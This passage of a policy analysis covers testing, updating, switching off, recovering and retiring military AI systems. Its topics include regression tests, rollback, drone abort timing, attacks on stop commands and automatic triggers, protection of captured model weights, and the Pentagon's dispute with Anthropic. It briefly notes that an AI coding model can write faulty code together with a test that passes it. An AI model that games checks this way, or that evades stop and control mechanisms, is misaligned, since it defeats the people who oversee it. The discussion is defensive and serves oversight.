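| Trigger | Checks that the model is at fault | A dirty lens explains the misses |
| New data | Collects and labels images of tanks in snow | Too few images for training and testing |
| Regression test | Runs the old and new versions on the same images | The new version loses a skill the unit needs |
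| Integration | Installs the new version on fielded hardware | It runs too slowly or upsets later components |
| Security assessment | Scans the model and its software and checks their origin | A risk the responsible official will not accept |
| Limited release | Gives the new version to one unit | It does worse there than the old version |
| Full release | Keeps the old version ready for a rollback | Errors pass a limit agreed beforehand |

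Developers normally add the snow images to the old training data. If they trained on snow alone, the model could lose much of what it had learned about other conditions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Testers again need a share of the new images that the developers have not seen. They should also refresh the independent test set from time to time, because developers learn a little more with each release about what scores well on it.

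Even a better model can cause problems elsewhere in the system. Host software often shows operators only the detections that score above a set confidence threshold. If the retrained model generally gives higher scores, the same threshold lets more detections through, and a crew used to 50 alarms a day may face 80. Testers therefore have to reset the threshold before they compare the two versions.

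Security work can send the team back to an earlier stage. Under the DoD cybersecurity guide, if a scan finds serious vulnerabilities, administrators fix the software that hosts the model, and data scientists then test the model again to check whether the fix has harmed it.

### How a better average can hide a loss

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to see whether anything that worked has broken. For a target detector, testers have to break the result down by type of target. Suppose they run both versions on the same 1,000 targets, with thresholds that give equal numbers of false alarms:

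| Target | Number in test | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 600 | 510 (85%) | 552 (92%) |
| Artillery | 300 | 240 (80%) | 264 (88%) |
| Missile launchers | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 886 (88.6%) |

The overall score rises by 4.6 percentage points, while the number of missed launchers triples from 10 to 30. Even if each type had equal weight, the score would fall only slightly, from 85% to 83.3%.

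The new version finds 66 more tanks and guns than the old one but 20 fewer launchers, so releasing it is the better choice only if missing a launcher is less than 3.3 times as harmful as missing a tank or gun. Troops within range of the launchers would probably consider it more harmful than that. The team could retrain the model with more launcher images, or lower the detection threshold for launchers and accept more false alarms. If the hardware has the capacity, it could also run the old model alongside the new one and use the old one only to find launchers.

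Testers also have to distinguish a real loss from chance. The most efficient way is to count only the images on which the versions differ. Suppose the new version misses 23 launchers that the old one found, and finds three that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. With only 20 launchers in the set, the same drop might appear as five losses and one gain, and a result at least that bad would occur by chance 11% of the time. Rare but important targets therefore need a larger share of the test set than they have in the field.

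Comparing many groups produces false warnings, just as monitoring many quantities does. Testing the flagged groups again on new images will usually show which warnings were real.

### How much to repeat

With ordinary code, engineers can trace which functions depend on the altered lines and repeat only the tests that involve those functions. Retraining a model can change every weight, so engineers cannot rule out in advance a change in how it performs on any given target or in any given condition. A workable rule is to repeat all the cheap tests after every change, then use their results and the nature of the change to decide which expensive tests to repeat.

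| Change | Tests to repeat, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Security patch to host software | Outputs on stored images, which should match the old ones, and timing |
| New confidence threshold | Misses and false alarms, plus a crew trial if the workload changes much |
| Same model retrained on more data | All tests on stored data and in simulation, plus live trials where the versions differ |
| New sensor or processor | The same tests, plus live trials with the new hardware |
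| Model from another supplier | Everything, including operational tests with crews |
| New mission | Everything that bears on the new mission, against new requirements |

Recordings can replace some live trials. If testers kept the sensor data from 299 successful missions, they can run the new version on it. Where its outputs match the old ones, the earlier result still holds, and testers need new trials only where the outputs differ. This works for a passive detector but works badly for a model that steers, because once the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording no longer shows what the vehicle's sensors would have picked up.

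### Limited release and rollback

A team can begin by running the new version beside the old one while showing operators only the old version's outputs. If a headquarters produces 5,000 outputs a day and the versions disagree on 3% of them, analysts have 150 cases to check each day. Like other differential tests, this one misses errors that both versions share. It also doesn't show how crews react to the new version, so one unit has to use it to find that out.

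A limited release is a poor way to find faults in how a system detects rare targets. If the unit using the update sees one launcher a week, it will take ten weeks to see ten, and even then a detector that misses 30% of launchers has a 15% chance of finding at least nine of them. The choice of unit also matters, because an enthusiastic unit with good technicians may get better results than other units can.

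If the new version fails, the team restores the old one. This requires the old weights, threshold and settings, and a compatible version of the host software. DoD points out that containers, which package a program with what it needs to run, make this easier. For an agent, the team must also restore the memory from before the update, or the old version will work from conclusions that the faulty one stored.

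A rollback brings back the old version's faults too. The detector will again miss tanks in snow, and any security hole the update closed will reopen. Sometimes it is safer to keep the new version and bar it from the tasks it does badly.

### Systems that keep learning in service

A system that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to test. If 100 vehicles each learn from their own patrols, there will soon be 100 different models, and testing one reveals little about the others. An enemy can manipulate what the system learns, for example by showing it harmless decoys until it stops reacting to real threats. Operators can also mistrain it by accident. If the software treats every alarm they accept as a correct label, a crew that accepts false alarms will train the model to repeat them.

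DoD treats deciding when a model stops learning as an operational risk decision, because the timing affects how an attacker can reach the model. Its guide leaves that decision to each organisation and advises controls on configuration and monitoring whatever the organisation decides.

The most cautious arrangement is to let a copy of the system learn while the fielded version stays frozen. At set intervals, testers take a snapshot of the copy, run the regression tests on it and release it like any other update. The fielded system therefore adapts more slowly than it would if it learned continuously.

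Some systems, such as a radio that learns to avoid jamming, are useful only if they adapt within minutes. Developers can restrict which settings may change and by how much, and testers can examine the extremes of that range. Testers can also give identical copies different sequences of experience, some of them hostile, and measure how much the copies then differ. In service, the software can check itself against a fixed set of stored examples and return to its last approved state if the score falls. This check detects forgetting, but not mistakes about anything missing from the stored set.

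### Security approval without a new authorisation

The published rules for approving an updated model are mostly American. The Pentagon requires an authorisation to operate, in which an authorising official accepts the security risk, for the infrastructure that hosts a model but not for the model itself. The model goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, in which staff identify the security requirements that apply to it and assess it against them. They then add the evidence to the host system's file, including the model's source, its training background and the results of scans and cybersecurity tests.

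According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The authorising official makes the final decision and should decide again if the system's risk changes. The guide acknowledges that no single standard defines what evidence is sufficient.

This division makes sense for security, because a new model is no reason to re-examine servers that haven't changed. But authorising officials are not responsible for performance, so the detector that lost its ability to recognise launchers could pass its security scan and be released unless someone else has the power to stop it.

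Continuous authorisation goes further by replacing periodic reapproval with a standing approval that depends on the organisation's ability to keep monitoring and defending the system. As of July 2025, the Pentagon had not yet defined special criteria for AI. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, directs authorising officials to accept standard machine-readable evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating assessments. Approval then rests largely on the automated process that builds and tests each version, which will catch a loss of launchers only if someone has included a launcher test.

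### When a new model passes as an ordinary update

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether Pentagon rules give programme offices enough direction on these matters. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which runs on equipment near the front and combines images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets, and, for comparison, a flight planner with no trained model. They took both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. At five points, from data rights to human oversight, they judged whether the guidance was explicit, partial or absent.

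For Targeting AI, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and that depended on supplementary documents. Guidance in the other four areas, including life-cycle management, was partial. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the weakness is specific to AI. Lugo and Davis found no clear triggers for retraining or reauthorising a model. They warn of "procedural flattening", in which a programme office treats a material change to a model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks on its performance. They also found no clear requirement to record which data, weights and settings went into each release. Without that record, a team may be unable to roll back with confidence.

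The study shows what the rules permit but does not measure how often it happens. It covers no real programme, and one researcher made all the ratings without a second rater to check them.

The study is probably too generous in one respect, though. Lugo and Davis rely on a White House procurement memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), for the handling of updates after a contract award. The memo requires contracts to let agencies evaluate AI regularly, and requires independent evaluations to use data defined by the agency. It also encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the previous version if the new one fails.

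But the memo does not apply to AI bought as a component of a national security system. The legal definition, which NIST's *national security system* glossary entry reproduces, includes systems that involve command and control of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. Targeting AI would almost certainly qualify, so the memo would not bind the programme that Lugo and Davis imagined. Even where the memo applies, its clauses on new versions and rollback are only encouraged. A military programme office can still copy them into its contracts, and probably should.

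The September instruction does cover national security systems, and it fills part of the gap. It requires military organisations to define measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. They still have to decide for themselves which model changes require new verification.

### Who controls a commercial model after delivery

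A supplier's control over a commercial model depends largely on where the model runs. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier can replace, restrict or withdraw it, and the government may not be able to roll back to the old version. If the weights run on government servers, the version changes only when the government installs another. Even then, how the supplier trained the model determines which requests it refuses, and the contract may limit its use.

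Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to summarise how the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that it accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

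The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic replied that the government was excluding it for disagreeing. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

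The Pentagon's concern is valid, because a test result applies only to the version tested. But every supplier that hosts its own model can change it after testing, and an "any lawful use" clause would not remove that ability or the refusals that the model learned in training. Government-held copies of the weights, notice of changes and a right to keep the old version would do more to protect the value of a test. Regression tests that count refusals would too, because a new version may decline requests that the old one answered.

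The courts have split, partly because there are two designations. They rest on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. In late August, a federal judge in California blocked one of the designations. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the ruling as finding that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

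On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar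 rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, and replacing it is the largest kind of update for testers.

### The case for speed and the testers' reply

The Department of War (2026) argued for fast updates in the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists authorisations, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

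There is a good argument for fielding updates quickly. The test evidence for an old model also goes out of date as the enemy and the surroundings change, so waiting has risks. The overnight retraining for Ukraine produced a usable system when the tested one was unsuitable. Delay also leaves known security holes open, and it keeps a detector that finds 84% of targets in use while one that finds 88.6% is held back.

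Testers reply that a team would have to run ten live trials a day to complete, within 30 days, the 299 failure-free trials that show a failure rate below 1%. Covering 20 sets of conditions would take about 200 trials a day. The 30 days start at public release, so they also include installation and security checks. The rule mainly concerns language models, which are easier to test quickly because many of their tests run entirely on computers. However, trials with staff officers still take time, and another version may be released before they finish.

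Testers can also object to the measures of success. The strategy calls for figures on deployment speed, use and mission impact, but sets no limit on errors. Heavy use is weak evidence of quality, since operators who trust a model too much will also use it a lot.

The September instruction takes a middle position. It describes testing as continuous, "not final gates", and tells operational testers to accept automated results that are realistic enough. However, it keeps periodic, independent government tests of cybersecurity. Congressional auditors have warned that fielding could outpace testing, so judging what is realistic enough is especially important.

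The same instruction encourages developers to use AI to write software, which will make updates more frequent. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, and that developers remain accountable for the code. The Department of War also requires review of automated tests that AI writes. This is sensible because a model that misunderstands a requirement can write faulty code and a test that the code passes. But reviewers, like operators, can be subject to automation bias, particularly when the code arrives faster than they can read it.

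Programmes would avoid much of the conflict between rapid updates and testing if they expanded a new version's role in steps. Automated regression tests can be finished in hours, and a version that passes them could go to one unit within 30 days for tasks where errors do little harm. The old version would continue to handle targeting until crews had tested the new one. Hegseth's strategy would allow this for a single programme, but its stated aim is rapid model updates "across all echelons".

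## Switching off a system in service, and systems that are lost or captured

If a fielded system becomes dangerous, someone has to restrict it or switch it off while developers build and test an update. Deactivation means switching off a system, or one of its functions, while it is still in service. It may last seconds, as when an operator calls off one attack, or months, as when a headquarters stops using a faulty detector until developers have repaired it.

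The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to have clear procedures for trained operators to switch those functions on and off. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as surveillance drones, or software outside a weapon system, such as planning tools. But the department's 2020 general AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate any deployed AI that behaves in unintended ways. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered a new version within 90 days, but none appears to be public.

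### Stopping a system or part of it

| Method | Signal it needs | Time it takes | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | A command from the operator | Seconds, mostly for noticing and deciding | The command does not arrive |
| Withdrawal of one function | A command, or a new setting between missions | Seconds, or until the vehicle returns | The function stays on |
| Return to a simpler mode | A command or an onboard trigger | Seconds, longer if a person takes over | The onboard trigger works, but nobody can steer remotely |
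| Time and area limits | A clock and a position | Almost none once the system reaches the limit | The clock works, but false or missing satellite signals weaken the area limit |
| Automatic shutdown | Readings from onboard sensors | Often under a second to detect the fault, longer to land or stop | It works as before |

Most of the delay in aborting an attack comes from the operator's reaction time. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, dives at 50 metres per second. The operator takes five seconds to notice that the target is a school bus and three to decide to abort. Sending the command takes another half a second, and the drone needs two seconds to pull away. The drone flies 525 metres in that time, so the abort comes too late if the operator first sees the bus when the drone is 400 metres away. A faster radio would save 25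 metres at most. An operator who watches several drones will need longer to notice.

Withdrawing one function keeps the rest of the system useful. If a detector begins to label farm lorries as missile launchers, a unit can turn off that label and keep the video. This is possible only if developers built the functions to be separable. Administrators can revoke an agent's permission to send orders, but this does not recall orders already sent or correct what other agents have stored in memory. Withdrawal is usually a stopgap until engineers can fix the fault. Directive 3000.09 normally requires tests to show, before a new autonomous weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

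In a simpler mode, a boat might go back to remote steering, or a drone might follow a fixed list of waypoints. Switching modes also needs testing, since the towed boat that tipped a captain into the water went out of control after an accidental change of mode. A person who takes over needs a few seconds to understand what the vehicle is doing.

Time and area limits work without an operator. A time limit is more robust because it needs no outside signal. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and stops after 20 minutes can travel at most 36 kilometres, plus whatever the wind adds, even if it is lost. An area limit depends on navigation. If a drone's position error grows by ten metres a minute after it loses satellite signals, it could be 200 metres off after 20 minutes, so planners have to set the programmed boundary at least that far inside the real one. Neither limit helps if the situation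 changes inside the permitted area, for instance because a bus arrives or a ceasefire begins.

Automatic shutdown relies on runtime assurance, a simple onboard program that can override the autonomous software. The program can issue an alert, gradually reduce what the system may do, start a recovery manoeuvre or shut the system down safely. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that defining the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is a significant challenge, because it depends on many quantities at once, which the program has to check in real time. The program also uses computing power.

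False alarms limit how drastic the automatic response should be. Suppose a monitoring program checks a drone once a second and gives a false alarm in one check in a million. Over 1,000 one-hour flights, it will raise about 3.6 false alarms. If a dangerous fault occurs in one of those flights, most of the alarms will still be false. That rate is tolerable if the drone responds by flying home, but too high if it responds by cutting its engine.

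### When the link fails

Designers can build a remote off switch in two ways. If the weapon carries on until it receives a command to stop, jamming prevents the operator from stopping the attack. If the weapon needs a repeated signal to continue, jamming ends the attack, and the enemy can protect a target by putting a jammer beside it. Designers can let the weapon tolerate a short gap in the signal, but in a ten-second gap the diving munition travels another 500 metres.

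Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. If its communications link is jammed, it can only end the engagement. But this rule does not prevent an autonomous weapon from continuing if it loses contact while still within those limits.

The directive is stricter about autonomous weapons that it classes as operator-supervised. Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest, though the directive does not say so outright, that a supervised weapon needs a way to stop that survives jamming, such as a cable or a signal it must keep receiving to continue.

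The Department of Defense's 2012 version addressed lost communications more directly. It required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable, after losing contact, to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits that sentence. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous under either version and would usually need senior approval.

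Removing a weapon's control link protects it from jamming of that link but also makes it impossible to recall. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others that struck the city and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.

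Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But according to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a particular station, and its software chose the target only in the last stretch of the flight. The drone then failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. It had no antenna, so once it was in the air, only a mechanism on board could have stopped it. The findings come from one side in the war, but the lack of an antenna is easier to check than a claim about software.

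### When stopping is not safe

A safe state is the condition in which a system does the least harm after something goes wrong. For a slow ground robot, that is usually standing still with its weapon disabled. Other systems need a different plan:

| System | What a sudden stop could cause | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | It falls on whatever is below | Fly home or land at a chosen site |
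| Loitering munition | Its live warhead falls in an unknown place | Disarm and fly to a disposal area |
| Uncrewed boat | It drifts into a shipping lane | Hold position away from traffic |
| Missile defence | Incoming missiles get through | Keep tracking and restrict only unsafe shots |
| Planning software | Staff lose orders in progress | Freeze new output and keep existing plans readable |

Each response can also fail. A damaged drone may not reach home, and a boat needs working navigation to hold its position. Operators therefore need to choose a second response before the mission, because they may have no link to send it over later.

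Missile defence is the hardest case because delay can be as harmful as error. Suppose ten missiles arrive within 60 seconds, and a crew has switched off automatic firing because it fears hitting a friendly aircraft. If the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, it can fire at only six missiles, and the other four get through. The crew might do better to forbid automatic shots only in the corridor that friendly aircraft use. Directive 3000.09 likewise defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives, and it rejects the idea of reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

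The directive also exempts some of these defences from senior review, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and it defends against sudden or overwhelming attacks by engaging objects rather than people. The exemption relies on the operator's ability to intervene, but an overwhelming attack leaves little time to do so. Tests for such a system should measure how often crews stop a wrong shot during an attack at full pace.

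Headquarters software can also become hard to switch off. Language models let Maven Smart System process more targets, and a headquarters that came to depend on them would lose four-fifths of its capacity to process targets if it turned them off. Staff who have not practised working at the slower pace may hesitate to turn the models off during a battle, even when they suspect a fault.

### Attacks on the off switch

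An enemy who can send a convincing stop command can ground a fleet without firing at it. Systems therefore need to verify that a command comes from an authorised sender and is not a recording of an earlier one. But verification can also block legitimate commands, because an operator with an expired key or a damaged terminal cannot stop a weapon. Requiring two people to approve an abort carries a similar risk, because the diving munition travels another 250 metres if the second person takes five seconds.

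An enemy can exploit automatic triggers by manipulating the conditions they monitor. Jamming the link can make drones return home. False satellite signals can make a drone calculate that it has crossed its boundary, and could also make a drone outside the boundary calculate that it is still inside. Testers should try such attacks on every trigger and record what the system does next, since an enemy can also lie in wait along a predictable route home.

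A supplier may also be able to switch a system off, particularly if it hosts the model. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, connects this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

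Under the clause, the government can still switch off a system. The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026) points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

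The government has good reason for this rule, because a unit in combat cannot plan around a supplier's change of mind. The rule is more troublesome when the supplier discovers a dangerous fault first, because it then has to find an official who can approve a shutdown, possibly at night and in the middle of an operation. The memorandum sets no deadline for that decision. Contracts could name the official and set a maximum wait.

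### Landmines as a precedent

Armed forces have long used weapons, such as landmines, that attack without an operator choosing the moment and that nobody can call back. Landmines are much simpler than drones, but the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets numerical limits on how often some mines may fail to switch themselves off. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. According to the United Nations' treaty register, the amended protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties.

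Anti-personnel mines that artillery, missiles or aircraft scatter from a distance must have two mechanisms. One destroys the mine automatically, and the other is a backup that makes it permanently inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. Makers must design the mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

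Of 10,000 activated mines, then, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. If 1,000 remain, the backup may fail in at most ten of them, or 1%. If *s* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *b* is the share of those in which the backup also fails, then *s* × *b* may not exceed 0.001. A maker whose self-destruct mechanism fails in only 2% of mines could therefore use a backup that fails in 5% of those. A slightly less reliable backup could also meet the limit if some mines self-destruct between day 30 and day 120.

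Having two mechanisms also makes the limit much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one complete mine in 1,000 still works, testers would need to test 2,995 mines without a failure. They could instead test the self-destruct mechanism on 36 mines and the backup on 368 mines with self-destruction disabled. If all 404 tests succeed, the results support the same conclusion with the same confidence. This holds only if the backup is as reliable when the self-destruct mechanism fails on its own as when testers disable it. A hard landing that breaks both mechanisms would invalidate the calculation. A flat battery could help, because it might stop the self-destruct timer but would also disarm the mine.

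The protocol applies the same limits to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. Its rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are looser. These mines need a self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate for them.

These are design limits. Performance in the field may be worse, and outsiders find it hard to check, as a recent case shows. In March 2026, Iranian media published pictures of mines near Shiraz. According to CBS News, experts told the investigative group Bellingcat that these appeared to be BLU-91/B anti-tank mines from the American Gator system. US Central Command declined to comment. According to MiGFlug's *Mines in the Street*, the mines can self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. A copy of Bellingcat's report posted on Fenix Insight adds that they become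 active two minutes after release, and that "a very small number" can fail to arm properly and explode. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they sometimes go off when civilians move them.

None of this establishes a failure rate. A Gator dispenser holds up to 94 mines, according to Common Dreams. If the mines just met the limits for anti-personnel mines, about nine from a full dispenser would remain after 30 days, and ten full dispensers would leave about one working mine after 120 days. To compare real mines with those figures, investigators would need to know how many mines the aircraft dropped, the timer setting, how many were still live after that time, and how thoroughly anyone had searched. A photograph of an intact mine does not prove that its timer failed, because the photograph may have been taken before the time ran out.

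Several features of the mine rules would suit drones and loitering munitions. Directive 3000.09 requires time and area limits but sets no maximum failure rate for them, and a programme could adopt one. A programme could also require two stopping mechanisms that work without a radio link, at least one of them independent of the AI software. A timer on a separate circuit is the closest equivalent to a mine's mechanism, and testers can run it thousands of times on a bench without recreating weather or terrain.

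A drone's battery limits its flight time, but running out of power does not necessarily make its warhead safe. A crashed munition can remain dangerous for years unless its fuse needs power from a battery that runs down. The protocol requires forces that scatter mines to record the estimated area, the number and type of mines, the time of delivery and the self-destruct settings. Equivalent records for lost drones, including their last known positions, would help clearance teams find them.

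The comparison has limits because a drone, unlike a mine that stays where it lands, can carry a fault several kilometres before its timer expires. A thirty-day deadline would also be meaningless for a weapon that flies for 40 minutes, so a drone's deadline would have to depend on its mission. The protocol defines a mine as a munition on or near the ground that is set off by the presence or proximity of a person or vehicle. A munition circling overhead does not fit that definition, but a drone that lands beside a road and explodes when a lorry approaches might.

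### Protecting a system that nobody can recover

An enemy who captures a drone can obtain its radio keys, its logs and the weights of its model. The weights are especially useful for designing decoys, because the enemy can test thousands of designs on a computer instead of trying each one in the field. An attack that testers had judged unlikely because it required full access to the model then becomes practical.

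Published American policy requires protection but gives few details. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have anti-tamper mechanisms, features that hinder or detect attempts to open, copy or alter a system, in proportion to the possible harm from unauthorised interference. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three senior officials verify that the protection is in place before fielding. The directive names no techniques and does not mention deleting keys. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of protections would help people defeat them, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well a lost system would resist examination.

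Encryption protects stored weights and logs from anyone who lacks the key. It is strongest when the drone is switched off and the key is not on board. A working drone needs the key or decrypted weights to run the model. If someone captures it while it is running, the model's secrecy depends on the hardware that protects the key or decrypted weights.

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. It suits a falling drone because a typical key is only 32 bytes long and can be erased quickly, whereas overwriting two gigabytes of weights at 100 megabytes per second takes 20 seconds. The system must also erase any decrypted weights in the processor's memory. Planned erasure at the end of a system's life is easier because the owner still holds the hardware and can check the result.

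A command from the operator is the most selective way to trigger deletion, but it needs a communications link. A sensor in the casing works without one, though a rough landing may set it off. A timer that deletes the keys after ten minutes without contact also works without a link, but ten minutes of jamming could disable every drone in the area. A longer delay reduces that risk but gives a captor more time. One compromise is for the timer to delete logs and radio keys in flight, but to delete the model only after the drone has landed or crashed.

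If each drone has its own key, a key captured from one cannot open the storage of the others. Separate keys do not protect the model if every drone carries the same weights, because the enemy needs to extract them only once. After a capture, the owner may therefore have to assume that the enemy knows the model's weaknesses, and watch for enemy decoys that exploit them. An explosive charge that destroys the electronics would offer more certainty but could injure whoever finds the wreck. The mine protocol addresses a related danger by banning self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device that still works after the mine has stopped working.

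### What examiners found in captured drones

The Russian V2U is one of the better-documented cases of an AI-enabled drone in enemy hands. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone's construction, electronics and suppliers in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor.

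The parts also suggested how the drone navigated. It had only one satellite-navigation module, which the examiners took as a sign that its designers had largely given up on satellite signals because of Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that it carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and that it presumably compared camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. If so, jamming satellite navigation would do little to stop it. Blocking its SIM card might cut its mobile link, but the drone could still attack without that link if its onboard software worked as the agency described.

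Ukraine's agency examined other models too. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes the agency's technical analysis of an upgraded Geran-2, a Russian attack drone based on the Iranian Shahed-136. Such examinations are good evidence about hardware and supply routes. Semafor reports that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Hardware is weaker evidence of what a drone can do, because finding a processor shows that a model could run on board but not how well it recognises targets.

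Examiners need the software or many observed attacks to learn what a system was trained to recognise. The Insider reports that developers had apparently trained the Zaporizhzhia drone's system to recognise propane tanks. Investigators could have read this from recovered files or inferred it from what the drones attacked. In the first case, the drone's storage was at least partly readable after the crash. Either way, Ukraine can use the finding by covering the tanks or setting out decoys away from people.

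## Retiring a system: withdrawal, erasure and proof of destruction

Decommissioning means permanently retiring a system, which includes withdrawing access, erasing data and weights, and disposing of hardware. Unlike the loss of a drone to the enemy, it usually happens on the owner's schedule.

Armed forces have published little about how they retire AI systems. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026), which announces a two-year project by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, refers to the "current opacity" of decommissioning practices. British guidance is thin. The life-cycle outline in *Principles into Practice*, an ethics tool that the government laboratory Dstl helped to produce, has a single line on decommissioning, which covers obsolescence, environmental impact and residual risk. The Pentagon's 2025 cybersecurity guide has two paragraphs on the subject.

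### When to retire a system

Software does not wear out as an airframe does after a certain number of flying hours, so nothing forces an owner to retire a model. UNIDIR says a system reaches the end of its life when it is no longer fit for purpose and further use creates safety and legal risks. Its researchers have not yet worked out how to recognise that point in software.

Before fielding a system, programmes can set their own triggers for retiring it. The most obvious is an error rate that stays above the agreed limit even after retraining. Others are the supplier no longer fixing security holes, the end of the mission, and the loss of training data or settings needed to rebuild the model. A model that cannot be rebuilt may still work well, but nobody will be able to repair its next fault.

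A minimum overall accuracy is a poor trigger for withdrawing a system. The detector in the quieter sector raised 293 alarms per 10,000 objects, and 95 of them were right. If an analyst spends two minutes on each alarm, each target found takes about six minutes. Suppose new camouflage cuts the detector's recall from 95% to 40%. It now raises 238 alarms, 40 of them right, and each target found takes about 12 minutes. If analysts can find a target in ten minutes without the detector, it is slowing them down, yet its overall accuracy has fallen only from 98.0% to 97.4%. To make this comparison, someone has to measure how fast analysts work unaided, preferably before they get out of practice.

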